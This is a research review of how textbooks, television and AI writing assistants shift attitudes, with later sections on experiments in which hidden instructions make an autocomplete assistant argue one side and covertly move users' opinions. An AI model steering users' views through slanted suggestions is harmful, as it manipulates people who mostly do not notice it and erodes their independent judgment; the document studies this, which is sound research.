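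These replies work well against the objection that students had memorized answers, but less well against the objection that they had learned which opinions were acceptable. The survey was private, and cautious students did not react to the books differently from bold ones, which is some evidence against the second objection. Cantoni and colleagues add that even if the books had only changed what people thought they could say, that change would matter politically.

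Answers to the question about democracy are hard to interpret because pupils with the new books had learned a definition of democracy that includes elections under one-party rule. Someone who accepted this definition could rate China as more democratic without thinking any better of how it is governed.

Fewer than one in five students had answered the original email, so in 2014 a team visited dormitories and persuaded 347 of 446 students who had not taken part to fill in the survey on paper. The effects had the same sign as before on eight of twelve measures. This is weak support, since chance alone would produce at least that many matches about one time in five. The effects on views of government and markets were also similar in size, which is more reassuring.

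Behaviour changed less than opinions. Students who had used the new books were 5.5 percentage points more likely never to have bought shares, which fits their doubts about markets. But they also seemed to avoid bonds, so they may have been more careful with money in general. They were no more likely to vote, join the Communist Party or work with classmates from minorities. Many had had little chance to vote, since Beijing's most recent local election had been in 2011, before the youngest of them arrived.

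Cantoni and colleagues used a survey of educated adults in mainland China to estimate how the new textbooks might later affect protest. Only about 3% of those surveyed had joined a demonstration, and people whose trust in local officials was one standard deviation higher were 2 percentage points less likely to have done so. The textbooks raised trust in local government by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which would imply a fall of half a percentage point, or about a sixth, in the share who protest. This assumes that trust keeps people from protesting, but people who have protested may trust officials less because of how officials treated them.

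It is also hard to say whether the books would affect other pupils more or less. Peking University students are unusually good at absorbing textbooks, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government.

### Taiwan's new history course

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, but China claims it as a province. From September 2006, senior high schools that prepared pupils for university taught Taiwan's history separately rather than as part of China's. The government, led by a party that favours independence, wanted pupils to feel more Taiwanese and less Chinese.

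Hong and Lyu (2025), in *Not Always a Panacea*, compared pupils who entered these schools just before and just after the change. They then subtracted the difference between the same age groups among people who had not taken the course, such as vocational school pupils. They used a 2013 survey with separate questions about how strongly people felt Taiwanese and how strongly they felt Chinese.

The course seems to have made pupils feel more Taiwanese, as the government hoped, but also more Chinese, which it had wanted to prevent. A survey that asked people to choose a point between "Taiwanese" and "Chinese" could have missed this, because the two changes would have cancelled out. The five-step scale in the Catalan surveys has the same weakness.

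Hong and Lyu think the course made pupils more interested in identity, which led them to seek out information about both sides. Pupils who had taken it cared more about identity and were more likely to follow both Taiwanese and Chinese media content. Those from cities that leaned towards China came to identify more as Taiwanese, and those from cities that leaned towards independence came to identify more as Chinese. Their parents' ethnicity and politics made no significant difference, unlike in Fouka's study of German-Americans, perhaps because high-school pupils pay less attention to their parents than younger children do. As adults, people who had taken the course held more moderate views on relations with China.

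This explanation rests on very few people. A typical survey in Taiwan includes about 35 people from each school year, and Hong and Lyu had to divide them further by type of school. They ran several checks for chance results and found a similar rise in dual identity when they pooled more surveys. Other researchers concluded that an earlier reform, a 1997 course for younger pupils called "Knowing Taiwan", did strengthen national identity. Hong and Lyu reply that this result reverses when they compare a different range of birth dates. For now, the evidence from Taiwan mainly shows that a new course can have effects its designers did not want.

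### New content in unchanged schools

China provides the best estimate of how much content can change students' views when the teachers, the timetable and the importance of the exam stay the same. Three years with new textbooks moved views of government by roughly 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. The effect was about as large among students who had left school several years earlier as among those who had just left, so it did not fade quickly. However, the surveys covered attitudes and beliefs about institutions. None measured Schwartz's values, and the effects on identity were the weakest.

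The contrast with Tanzania suggests that lesson content changes identity more when the rest of a child's life changes too. Tanzanian children read about national unity in villages where the old authorities had gone, while pupils in China went home to the same families and neighbours. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including the pupils' ages, so this is only a plausible reading.

Taiwan's free press and competing parties may not explain its different result. Cantoni and colleagues found that students in China who used foreign media responded to the new books about as much as those who did not, so access to other views was apparently not enough to protect students from the books' influence. The difference may lie in the subject. Taiwanese politicians argued about identity constantly, so pupils already knew that the new history book took a side, whereas the trustworthiness of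 a provincial court is a much less familiar controversy.

Even in China, the effect did not come from the textbooks' content alone, because pupils had to study the books closely. The effect persisted among science students, for whom less depended on the exam, but this does not show that it would persist if nothing did. No pupil in any of these studies was free to ignore the lessons, so the studies cannot show how far the same material would persuade people who could choose whether to read it.

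## Television as a voluntary source of new norms, 1965 to the 2010s

Television viewers choose to watch, as most users of AI assistants choose to use them, and no exam tests what viewers remember. Television also reaches adults and children at the same time, whereas a new textbook reaches only pupils in the grade that uses it. If viewers' norms change anyway, compulsion and youth cannot fully explain why people's norms change.

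Television signals, like China's textbooks, reached some places years before others, so researchers can make the same kind of comparison. This comparison measures the effect of being able to watch. The effect of actually watching is probably larger, since some people within reach of a signal had no set or ignored it. Access to mass media may also not change attitudes. Voigtländer and Voth, for example, found no sign that radio and film had made German towns more antisemitic.

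### Small families in Brazilian soap operas

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. China's fell about as sharply, but under government pressure. Brazil never had a policy to limit births, and for a time it banned advertising for contraception. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) tested whether soap operas had contributed to the decline in Brazil.

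The network Rede Globo, which began broadcasting in 1965, made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, or *novelas*. A typical one drew 60 to 80 million viewers. In the 115 *novelas* that La Ferrara and colleagues coded, 72% of leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. The *novelas* did not discuss family planning. Their families were small partly because a plot about four or five households becomes unmanageable if each has many children.

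Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Richer areas, where women already had fewer children, tended to get it first. La Ferrara and colleagues therefore looked at how births changed within each area when the signal arrived, after allowing for the national trend. They found no extra decline in the ten years before Globo came. Births then dropped almost at once and stayed lower for the next ten years. Governments gave out television licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo was expanding into areas where birth rates were already falling.

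A woman whose area received Globo was 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in any given year, against an average of about 9%. Two more years of schooling made a similar difference. But Globo explains only a small part of the national decline in fertility. Between 1970 and 1991, the average number of children that women aged 15 to 49 had borne fell from 2.98 to 2.36. After allowing for changes in each area's wealth, marriage rate and other characteristics, La Ferrara and colleagues estimate that Globo lowered this average by 0.03, about a twentieth of the fall. An estimate based on years of coverage is a reduction of 0.01 per year, so ten years of Globo would have lowered an area's average by 0.1, about a sixth of the fall.

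Globo had no detectable effect on births among women under 25, but it lowered the chance of giving birth by 8% among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11% among those aged 35 to 44. Women had their first child at about the same age but stopped having children sooner. Among women aged 30 to 49, a year of coverage during their thirties had about twice the effect of a year during their teens. This fits poorly with the idea that only the young are open to change, though a mother of three can also act on a wish for a smaller family more easily than a teenager can. The effect was strongest among poorer women, which the published version (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) also reports.

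Television might have reduced births for reasons unrelated to the stories, such as advertisements that made people want to spend their money on other things. La Ferrara and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the *novelas* mattered, though they call it only suggestive:

- In 33% of the areas with Globo, the twenty most popular names for children born in 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's *novelas*. The figure was 8.5% in areas without Globo, or 4 areas out of 47.
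- A rival commercial network, SBT, relied heavily on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no detectable effect on births.
- Births fell more among women who were close in age to that year's heroines.

The names show that parents were watching and borrowing from what they saw, but choosing a name is a much smaller decision than deciding against another child. The result for SBT is evidence against advertising as the main cause, but SBT had a much smaller audience, so a similar effect on its viewers would have been harder to detect.

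### Cable television in Indian villages

The Brazilian census recorded how many children women had, but not their attitudes. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied both, using an annual survey of people in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television arrived in 21 of these villages during the survey, while 91 had it throughout and 68 never got it. Jensen and Oster compared each woman's answers before and after cable arrived, allowing for changes over the same years in the other villages.

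Interviewers asked women whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. They also asked who made household decisions, whether the women needed permission to go out, and whether the women wanted their next child to be a boy. In the year cable arrived, women became less tolerant of beating, gained more say at home and had a weaker preference for sons. They were also less likely to be pregnant.

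*All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) reran the analysis with the original data and gives results for single questions. The share of women who accepted wife-beating for bad cooking fell by 7 percentage points, and the share with a say in major purchases rose by 8. Most of these results concern attitudes or self-reported behaviour, so some women may only have learned from television what a modern wife is supposed to say, though this would not easily explain the fall in pregnancies.

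The survey did not record which programmes people watched, so the cause could have been soap operas, news or something else. Women without a television at home gained autonomy too. They may have watched at a neighbour's house, or picked up new ideas from women who watched, which would be horizontal transmission.

### The dispute over the Indian results

Iversen and Palmer-Jones could reproduce most of the published figures but disagreed with Jensen and Oster about what they meant, partly because Jensen and Oster's article had described one question incorrectly. In the state of Tamil Nadu, interviewers had asked whether a man may beat a wife who misuses household money or spends it on herself. They had avoided the original question, about dowry, because an alleged dowry murder had been in the news there. The article said the question was whether a man may beat his wife if her parents fail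 to provide the money or jewellery he expected, so about 80% of women in the state seemed to agree with that, compared with 3% in a national survey.

The size of the effect depends on how one measures tolerance and on whose answers one counts:

| Measure | Change when cable arrived |
|---|---|
| Situations in which beating is acceptable, out of six | −0.16 |
| The same, without the misdescribed question | −0.11 |
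| Share of women who reject beating in every situation | −0.2 percentage points |
| Situations out of six, women with some education | −0.32 |
| Situations out of six, women with no education | −0.06 |

The second figure is only marginally significant, and the third is effectively zero. Jensen and Oster had already replied to an earlier version of the critique, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* (2014). They counted 18 reasonable ways to build the index and noted that only one made the result statistically insignificant. The economist Berk Özler sided with them in the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?* and accused the critics of data mining. He counted 54 tests on subgroups, and said the critics had not corrected for the likelihood that some would give striking results by chance.

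Jensen and Oster make the stronger argument about the index. The question of whether a man may beat his wife for spending money on herself still measures tolerance of beating, so the mistaken description is a poor reason to drop it. The zero-tolerance measure is also very strict. If a woman used to accept beating in five situations and now accepts it in one, the measure counts her as unchanged.

The difference by education is a more serious problem. It appears in the results on both autonomy and beating, and women with no education made up 54% of the sample. In villages with cable, 83% of uneducated women with a set at home watched at least once a week, as did 38% of those without one, so the difference is not simply due to a lack of viewing. In Brazil, by contrast, television had its largest effect on the least educated. Nobody has explained the difference, and it would be hard to explain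 without a record of what the Indian women watched.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also object that 21 villages are too few. A study this small will usually miss a modest effect, and any effect it does find is more likely to be exaggerated or a fluke. Something else may also have changed in those villages in the year cable came. Jensen and Oster called their evidence that cable increased school enrolment only suggestive, and it looks even weaker after the critics' corrections. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some women's attitudes shifted within a year, but not that cable television changed rural India as a whole.

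### Entertainment and voting in Italy

Italian commercial television in the 1980s had almost no political content. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) studies Mediaset, a group of private channels that the businessman Silvio Berlusconi assembled early in the decade. Light entertainment filled 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%, while the state broadcaster, RAI, devoted more than half of its airtime to news and educational programmes. Mediaset introduced news bulletins only in 1991, and Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993, three months before an election.

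Mediaset's signal reached about half the population in 1985 and nearly everyone by 1990. Large, prosperous towns tended to get it first, and they might have voted differently anyway. Durante and colleagues avoided this problem by using Italy's hills. Two towns can be equally far from a transmitter while a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. For each municipality, they calculated the strength of the signal in 1985 and the strength it would have had over flat ground. They then estimated:

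voteₘ = β × signalₘ + γ × flat-ground signalₘ + other characteristicsₘ + εₘ

voteₘ is Forza Italia's percentage of the vote in municipality m. The equation holds the flat-ground signal constant, so β reflects only the terrain between town and transmitter. The other characteristics include altitude, income and education, and the comparison is between municipalities in the same small area. Durante and colleagues also checked five elections from 1976 to 1992, before the party existed, and found that signal strength did not predict the results.

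In 1994 Forza Italia won 0.85 percentage points more of the vote for each additional standard deviation of Mediaset's signal strength. Municipalities that Mediaset reached early had received its broadcasts for only about three years longer than the others. If the effect grows steadily with time, a decade of entertainment television added about 1.5 points to the party's national vote. The study cannot show how soon the effect began, because Forza Italia first ran in 1994.

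The gap lasted for five elections and was still 1.0 points in 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with very different policies, won about half a point more in the municipalities with early access. A few extra years of viewing therefore made a difference to voting long after everyone had the same channels. Mediaset stayed on the air throughout, so the results do not show whether the effect would have survived if the programmes had stopped.

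In voter surveys, the effect appeared only among people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the age groups that watched the most television. The estimates of 7.8 and 9.8 percentage points are probably too high. These groups made up about a fifth of voters, so shifts of that size would have raised the party's total by almost 2 points, about twice the effect found in the election results.

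Durante and colleagues give different explanations for younger and older viewers. People who had early access to Mediaset as children did worse on reading and number tests as adults and were less interested in politics. Berlusconi's plain language may have suited them. The researchers calculated the share of common words that politicians used on a well-known political show, according to an interview in Good Authority's *Junk television promoted populist politics long before Fox News and Trump*. Only Beppe Grillo, the founder of the Five Star Movement, spoke as simply as Berlusconi. Older viewers had grown attached to the channels and stayed for the news, which strongly favoured Berlusconi. For them, the entertainment may only have attracted an audience for more ordinary propaganda.

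Early access to Mediaset also made people 6 percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want their vote, and 4 points more likely to agree that immigrants take jobs. It had no detectable effect on views about abortion, same-sex couples or unmarried couples, the topics in the study closest to tradition in Schwartz's sense. The study is therefore better evidence that television changed people's political tastes than that it changed their values.

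### Stories without an argument

La Ferrara and colleagues describe an experiment from the early 1990s that suggests how the *novelas* might have worked. A researcher named Herzog asked Brazilian women to use photographs and drawings to put together a typical television family and a typical ordinary one. The women made the television families small, rich and happy, and the ordinary families poor and unhappy, with more children. They had apparently learned to associate small families with a good life, although the *novelas* did not argue for having fewer children.

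This kind of influence is hard to resist because it gives people little to disagree with. German Lutherans in Ohio knew what the state had taken out of their children's schools and could teach it themselves on Sundays. But a Brazilian mother who might have walked out of a lecture on birth control could follow a childless heroine for months without feeling that anyone was trying to persuade her.

Some of the writers wanted to change viewers' minds. Military censorship had left several of them in political trouble, and they used their plots to promote women's independence and criticize machismo. But small families also suited the plots, so part of the effect on births may have been unintended.

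Television characters and their way of life explain the Brazilian results well and are a plausible explanation for the Indian ones. They explain much less of the Italian results, for which the proposed causes are weaker skills, simpler language and loyalty to a channel.

Adults changed in all three countries, while the panel studies found adults' views mostly settled. Both findings could be true, because Kiley and Vaisey's measure leaves out any movement that carries everyone in the same direction, and a popular programme could produce such a movement. People can also change what they do while their values stay the same. For example, a woman who has always wanted a comfortable life for her children may have two instead of five after repeatedly seeing on television how a family of four might live.

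## Experiments with AI writing assistants, 2023 to 2026

People who write with an AI assistant may put its sentences into their own text, whereas television viewers only watch other people live differently. Older psychological research found that changing what people write can change what they think. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether this happens in co-writing, where an AI assistant suggests how to continue a text as someone writes it. Unlike researchers studying schools or television, they could randomly assign who got the assistant, but most participants used it only once, for a few minutes.

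### How an assistant acquires a slant

A language model predicts likely next words from the text it receives. When a writer pauses, the assistant sends the model what the writer has typed so far, and a second or two later a continuation appears in grey after the cursor. The writer can accept it with the tab key or dismiss it by continuing to type. Whoever runs the assistant can also send the model instructions that the writer doesn't see, and these change which words it predicts.

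*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first demonstration that co-writing can shift opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from a language model, and the program inserted a hidden instruction before their text telling the model to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. When a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model continued that argument, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

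People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the view it suggested in their writing. Their opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had seen suggestions favourable to social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, who had written alone (d = 0.22). Critical suggestions shifted opinions in the opposite direction by nearly as much (d = 0.19).

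### Five topics and a list of arguments

Jakesch and colleagues had chosen a topic on which few people hold entrenched views, and they asked participants about their prior views only at the end. Much the same team improved on both points in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which consisted of two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The table is based on Dolan's (2026) description in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

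| | School-testing experiment | Four-topic experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Essay topic | Standardized testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Slant of the suggestions | In favour of testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
| Language model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Comparisons | People who wrote alone, and people who first read a list of the assistant's arguments | A control group, and each person's own opinion some weeks earlier |
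| Warnings about the slant | None | Before or just after writing, for some participants |

In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested a continuation claiming that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

After writing, participants rated their position on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". The survey mixed this question with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose of the study. On average, people who had seen slanted suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than those who had not. This could mean that about half the group moved by one step, or that about an eighth moved from one end of the scale to the other.

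The four-topic experiment is the more convincing of the two because it tracked individuals. People who saw slanted suggestions moved away from the opinion they had given weeks before, while the control group did not. Many Americans have held a view on the death penalty for years, so the influence is apparently not limited to subjects people have barely thought about.

In the school-testing experiment, people who read the arguments as a list before writing were less affected than people who received them as suggestions while writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by getting people to put slanted views into their own writing. This is plausible, but people may also have paid more attention to the suggestions. A reader can skim a list and forget much of it before finishing the essay, whereas a suggestion arrives when the writer is looking for something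 to say.

About 30% of participants accepted no suggestions, yet their views also shifted. Because they chose to refuse, they may have differed from the control group from the start, but that probably doesn't explain the result. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none started out disagreeing with it more than average, which would have made their shift look smaller than it was.

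### Why opinions might follow the essay

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism, and named three candidates.

Under self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly from what they do. Someone with no firm opinion on standardized tests who has just written a page in favour of them may conclude that they support the tests. Under cognitive dissonance theory, a writer notices that the essay conflicts with their opinion and changes the opinion to match. Both theories require people to write something slanted before their views change. Biased scanning requires only that arguments for one side are fresh in the writer's mind when they answer the survey.

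Dissonance, at least as a conscious adjustment, fits the results worst, because most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Self-perception fits the weaker effect of the list. Jakesch and colleagues also support it by citing the strong influence on people who accepted suggestions often, but this is weak evidence because those people tended to agree with the assistant already. The results for people who accepted no suggestions are hard to explain by self-perception, but not by biased scanning.

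Self-perception may still apply to writers if an assistant's suggestions changed what they wrote in their own words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, and replayed each session while the writer described what they had been thinking. Suggestions often appeared while people were still working out what to say, and the writers dropped their own thought to judge the suggested one. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Even people who disliked a suggestion sometimes stayed on its subject to argue against it.

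Bhat and colleagues then sorted the text of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment into twenty topics. Not counting suggested text that people accepted, the odds that they wrote about a topic were 1.65 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it. For example, if 20 in 100 people would otherwise have mentioned bullying, about 29 would do so after seeing a suggestion about it. Even a writer who never accepted a suggestion could therefore end up writing about the harms of social media and infer their own opinion from what they wrote.

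The figure of 1.65 probably exaggerates the assistant's influence, because its suggestions continue whatever the writer has begun. Someone already writing about bullying will see suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and also suggests that the assistant had an influence, since people with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. But those essays include the suggested text that people accepted, and Bhat and colleagues did not test whether people who accepted nothing changed their minds in this way.

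Another proposed explanation is self-persuasion, people's tendency to be more convinced by arguments they have made or developed themselves. One writer accepted the assistant's bland sentence about social media connecting people around the world, felt that it needed support, and added their own experience as evidence.

Part of the shift probably happened because the suggestions contained good arguments people hadn't considered. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the arguments had gradually won people over, the essays should have become more slanted as they went on.

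Biased scanning seems to explain the most with the fewest assumptions, though several of the explanations may be true at once. How long an opinion lasts may depend on which explanation dominates. An opinion that depends on having certain arguments fresh in mind should fade as people forget them, but one that a person has defended with their own experience may last longer.

### Warnings that did not work

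Roughly three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant in the co-writing experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 experiment, even when the assistant contradicted people's own views, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were one-sided.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected telling people about the slant to help, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the four-topic experiment, they warned some participants before they wrote and told others just afterwards. Neither group's views shifted any less. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci says a little more cautiously that the warnings did not reliably reduce the influence, so a small benefit is still possible.

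A warning may fail because people still don't know which sentence to distrust. Even writers who know the assistant is biased have to judge each suggestion, and most suggestions look sensible one at a time. By then they have also read the argument, and knowing its source doesn't make it harder to remember. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside the suggestion. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, which makes sense if the damage occurs while people are still deciding what to say.

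The results are weak evidence that people cannot resist a slanted assistant, because participants in an online study had little reason to try. A person with a mild opinion on fracking has much less to defend than the German Lutherans in Ohio who turned to Sunday schools to protect something they valued.

### Assistance without a deliberate slant

Most people who write with AI help use a product that nobody has instructed to take a side on the death penalty, but ordinary assistance could still change the position a text takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 of them to have access to a chatbot, which they could use however they liked.

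About half of those 55 had the chatbot write much of the essay. Among these heavy users, the proportion of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

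Participants in the randomized trial chose how much to use the chatbot, so this comparison was not itself randomized. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them. The fair comparison is between everyone who had access and everyone who did not. If the light users' essays were no more neutral than the control group's, the difference between those two groups would be only about half as large, and in a study of 100 people it could easily be due to chance. The trial also used another language model to judge the position each essay took, but did not measure what the writers thought about money afterwards.

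Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection by asking three language models to revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, and comparing the results with the students' own revisions. The models often changed the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models' revisions of these essays tended to favour the cars. However, the evidence that they changed the students' conclusions consists mainly of examples like this one, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

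The same paper looks at reviews of papers submitted to a major AI conference, where reviewers had good reason to be careful and were not supposed to use AI to write their reviews. About 9,000 of the submitted papers had one review by a person and one that detection software classed as AI-generated. The average score was 4.13 in the human reviews and 4.43 in the AI-generated ones. The difference is 0.30 points, not the full point stated in the paper's abstract. Reviewers who had an AI write their reviews may also have been more lenient, or less interested, to begin with.

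*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that AI assistance made writers seem more opinionated. In the study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph giving their view. One of three AI models then wrote its own version from the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Other people, who did not know that AI was involved, judged both versions. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident based on the AI-assisted version.

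These results can be reconciled. Röttger and colleagues' models already had the writer's position and produced a stronger case for it. A chatbot that receives only a question about money and happiness has no position to support, so it would naturally present both sides. Making people sound surer of their existing views also differs from shifting everyone in the same direction, since supporters and opponents of a policy may move in opposite directions.

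Writers edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, mostly lightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, although most disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. Pop-up warnings about such distortions didn't reliably change how often writers edited or preferred the AI's version. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help either. The exaggeration fell by about half when the model generated several drafts and a separate program picked the one it predicted would distort the writer's position least. But writers then preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to use this method.

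Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across, not whether the writers themselves became more extreme. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, approving a more strident version of their own argument might make them more extreme, but this is a guess. There is better evidence for an effect on other readers. In another experiment, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' unaided paragraphs did. An assistant can therefore influence people who never use it, through horizontal transmission from those who do.

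### From one essay to a lasting change

None of these studies asked participants for their opinions again days or weeks after they had written with an assistant, and no other study appears to have done so. The four-topic experiment lasted several weeks, but the gap came before participants wrote the essay. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they had caused was probably temporary. They later explained the experiment to participants and gave them a balanced account of the subject, so any later survey would also have measured the effect of that explanation.

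The panel studies of adults' attitudes suggest that much of the shift would disappear. A half-point shift just after writing an essay could be one of the temporary departures from people's settled views that Kiley and Vaisey found, except that the assistant determines its direction.

The experiments also measured attitudes rather than values. Someone persuaded by the suggestion about cruel and unusual punishment could have changed their view of the death penalty without caring more about kindness.

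The setting probably made slanted suggestions more influential than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose a strong slant on purpose, and commercial assistants are usually less one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so few had much reason to choose their words carefully. People who spent four to six minutes writing were less affected than those who hurried, but their essays still clearly favored the assistant's side. A politician drafting a speech might be more careful, though the conference reviewers' example gives reason to doubt this.

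But millions of people may rely on the same model. Naaman observes that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to decide an American election. For that to happen, the shift would have to last until polling day despite everything else voters heard, and change how they voted as well as what they thought about one issue.

Repeated use might make up for a short-lived effect. Even if a shift in opinion wore off within a day, someone who wrote about the same subject with the same slanted assistant every morning could hold the shifted opinion much of the time. But few people write about a subject like fracking every day.

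## More uniform writing and ideas since 2022

Even without deliberate slant, an AI assistant can make people's writing more alike, because millions of users get suggestions from a few similar language models. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave researchers a rough dividing line for before-and-after comparisons. They have since looked for growing similarity in writing style, ideas, cultural references, and the facts people are likely to read.

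### How a small pull reduces the spread

Suppose everyone moves a fraction a of the way towards one common point:

new position = (1 − a) × old position + a × common point

The gap between any two people shrinks to (1 − a) times its old size, and so does the standard deviation. The variance is the standard deviation squared, so it shrinks to (1 − a)² times its old size. If a is 0.1, the standard deviation falls by 10% and the variance by 19%.

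If five writers average 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 words per sentence, and an assistant pulls each of them a tenth of the way towards 20, their averages become 11, 15.5, 20, 24.5 and 29. The standard deviation falls from 7.1 to 6.4, and the group's average stays at 20. If the assistant pulled them the same fraction of the way towards 30 instead, the spread would shrink by the same amount, but the group's average would rise to 21, which is a common shift as well as homogenization.

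The formula assumes that everyone uses the assistant. In a 2025 Brookings survey cited in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), 16% of people said they used language models for communication or social media. If only those people moved a tenth of the way towards the average, the whole population's variance would fall by about 3%, which would be hard to detect.

### Writing style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles from the website Patch, and abstracts of computer-science papers. For each month from January 2018, the researchers calculated the variance of "writing complexity", a score that combines several features of a text, including its vocabulary. They also used detection software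 to estimate how many of the texts were AI-generated.

After ChatGPT's release, the variance trended downwards in all three collections. The abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018, but their variance then fell nearly three times as fast. The Reddit stories had shown no clear trend before the release. Variance in local news had been rising slightly, but it dropped abruptly at the launch and kept falling. The sudden drop is odd because few local reporters can have switched to ChatGPT in its first weeks.

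If AI use caused the change, more AI-generated text in one month should help predict lower variance in later months. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for local news. The Reddit result isn't very reliable, because the test used 20 months of earlier data for each prediction in a series of only 83 months. The linguist Tom Juzek warns in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show" in claims that AI is changing language.

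An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table shows how much the variance in writing complexity changed.

| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, correct grammar | −18% | −24% |
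| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, correct grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

The paper summarizes the reductions in variance as 21–50%. If every text had moved towards one common point, a 21% reduction would mean that each had moved 11% of the way there, and a 50% reduction would mean 29%.

The rewriting mostly preserved the texts' overall meaning. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 against their originals. But these scores depend heavily on subject and vocabulary, so a text can score highly even if its conclusion has changed. The grammar correction that reversed a student's point about self-driving cars in Abdulhai and colleagues' study might well have scored above 0.95.

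Rewriting also made it harder to infer authors' characteristics from their texts. Programs that Sourati and colleagues trained to do this did worse on the rewritten versions, though still better than chance. They more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and younger authors for older ones. Rewriting therefore seems to have pulled texts towards the style of particular groups rather than towards the average.

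### Ideas and cultural references

Similar prose can express different ideas. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared ideas directly by giving 22 language models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. The models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did, even after the researchers controlled for differences in answer structure. This suggests that switching to another company's assistant would not add much variety.

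People's ideas should converge less than the models' do, because people do not simply copy what a model gives them. *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a review that pools earlier studies, finds a small but statistically significant increase in similarity when people create things with AI. The effect is stronger in tasks with a narrow subject than in open-ended ones. The review also finds signs that people's ideas may remain more alike after they stop working with the AI.

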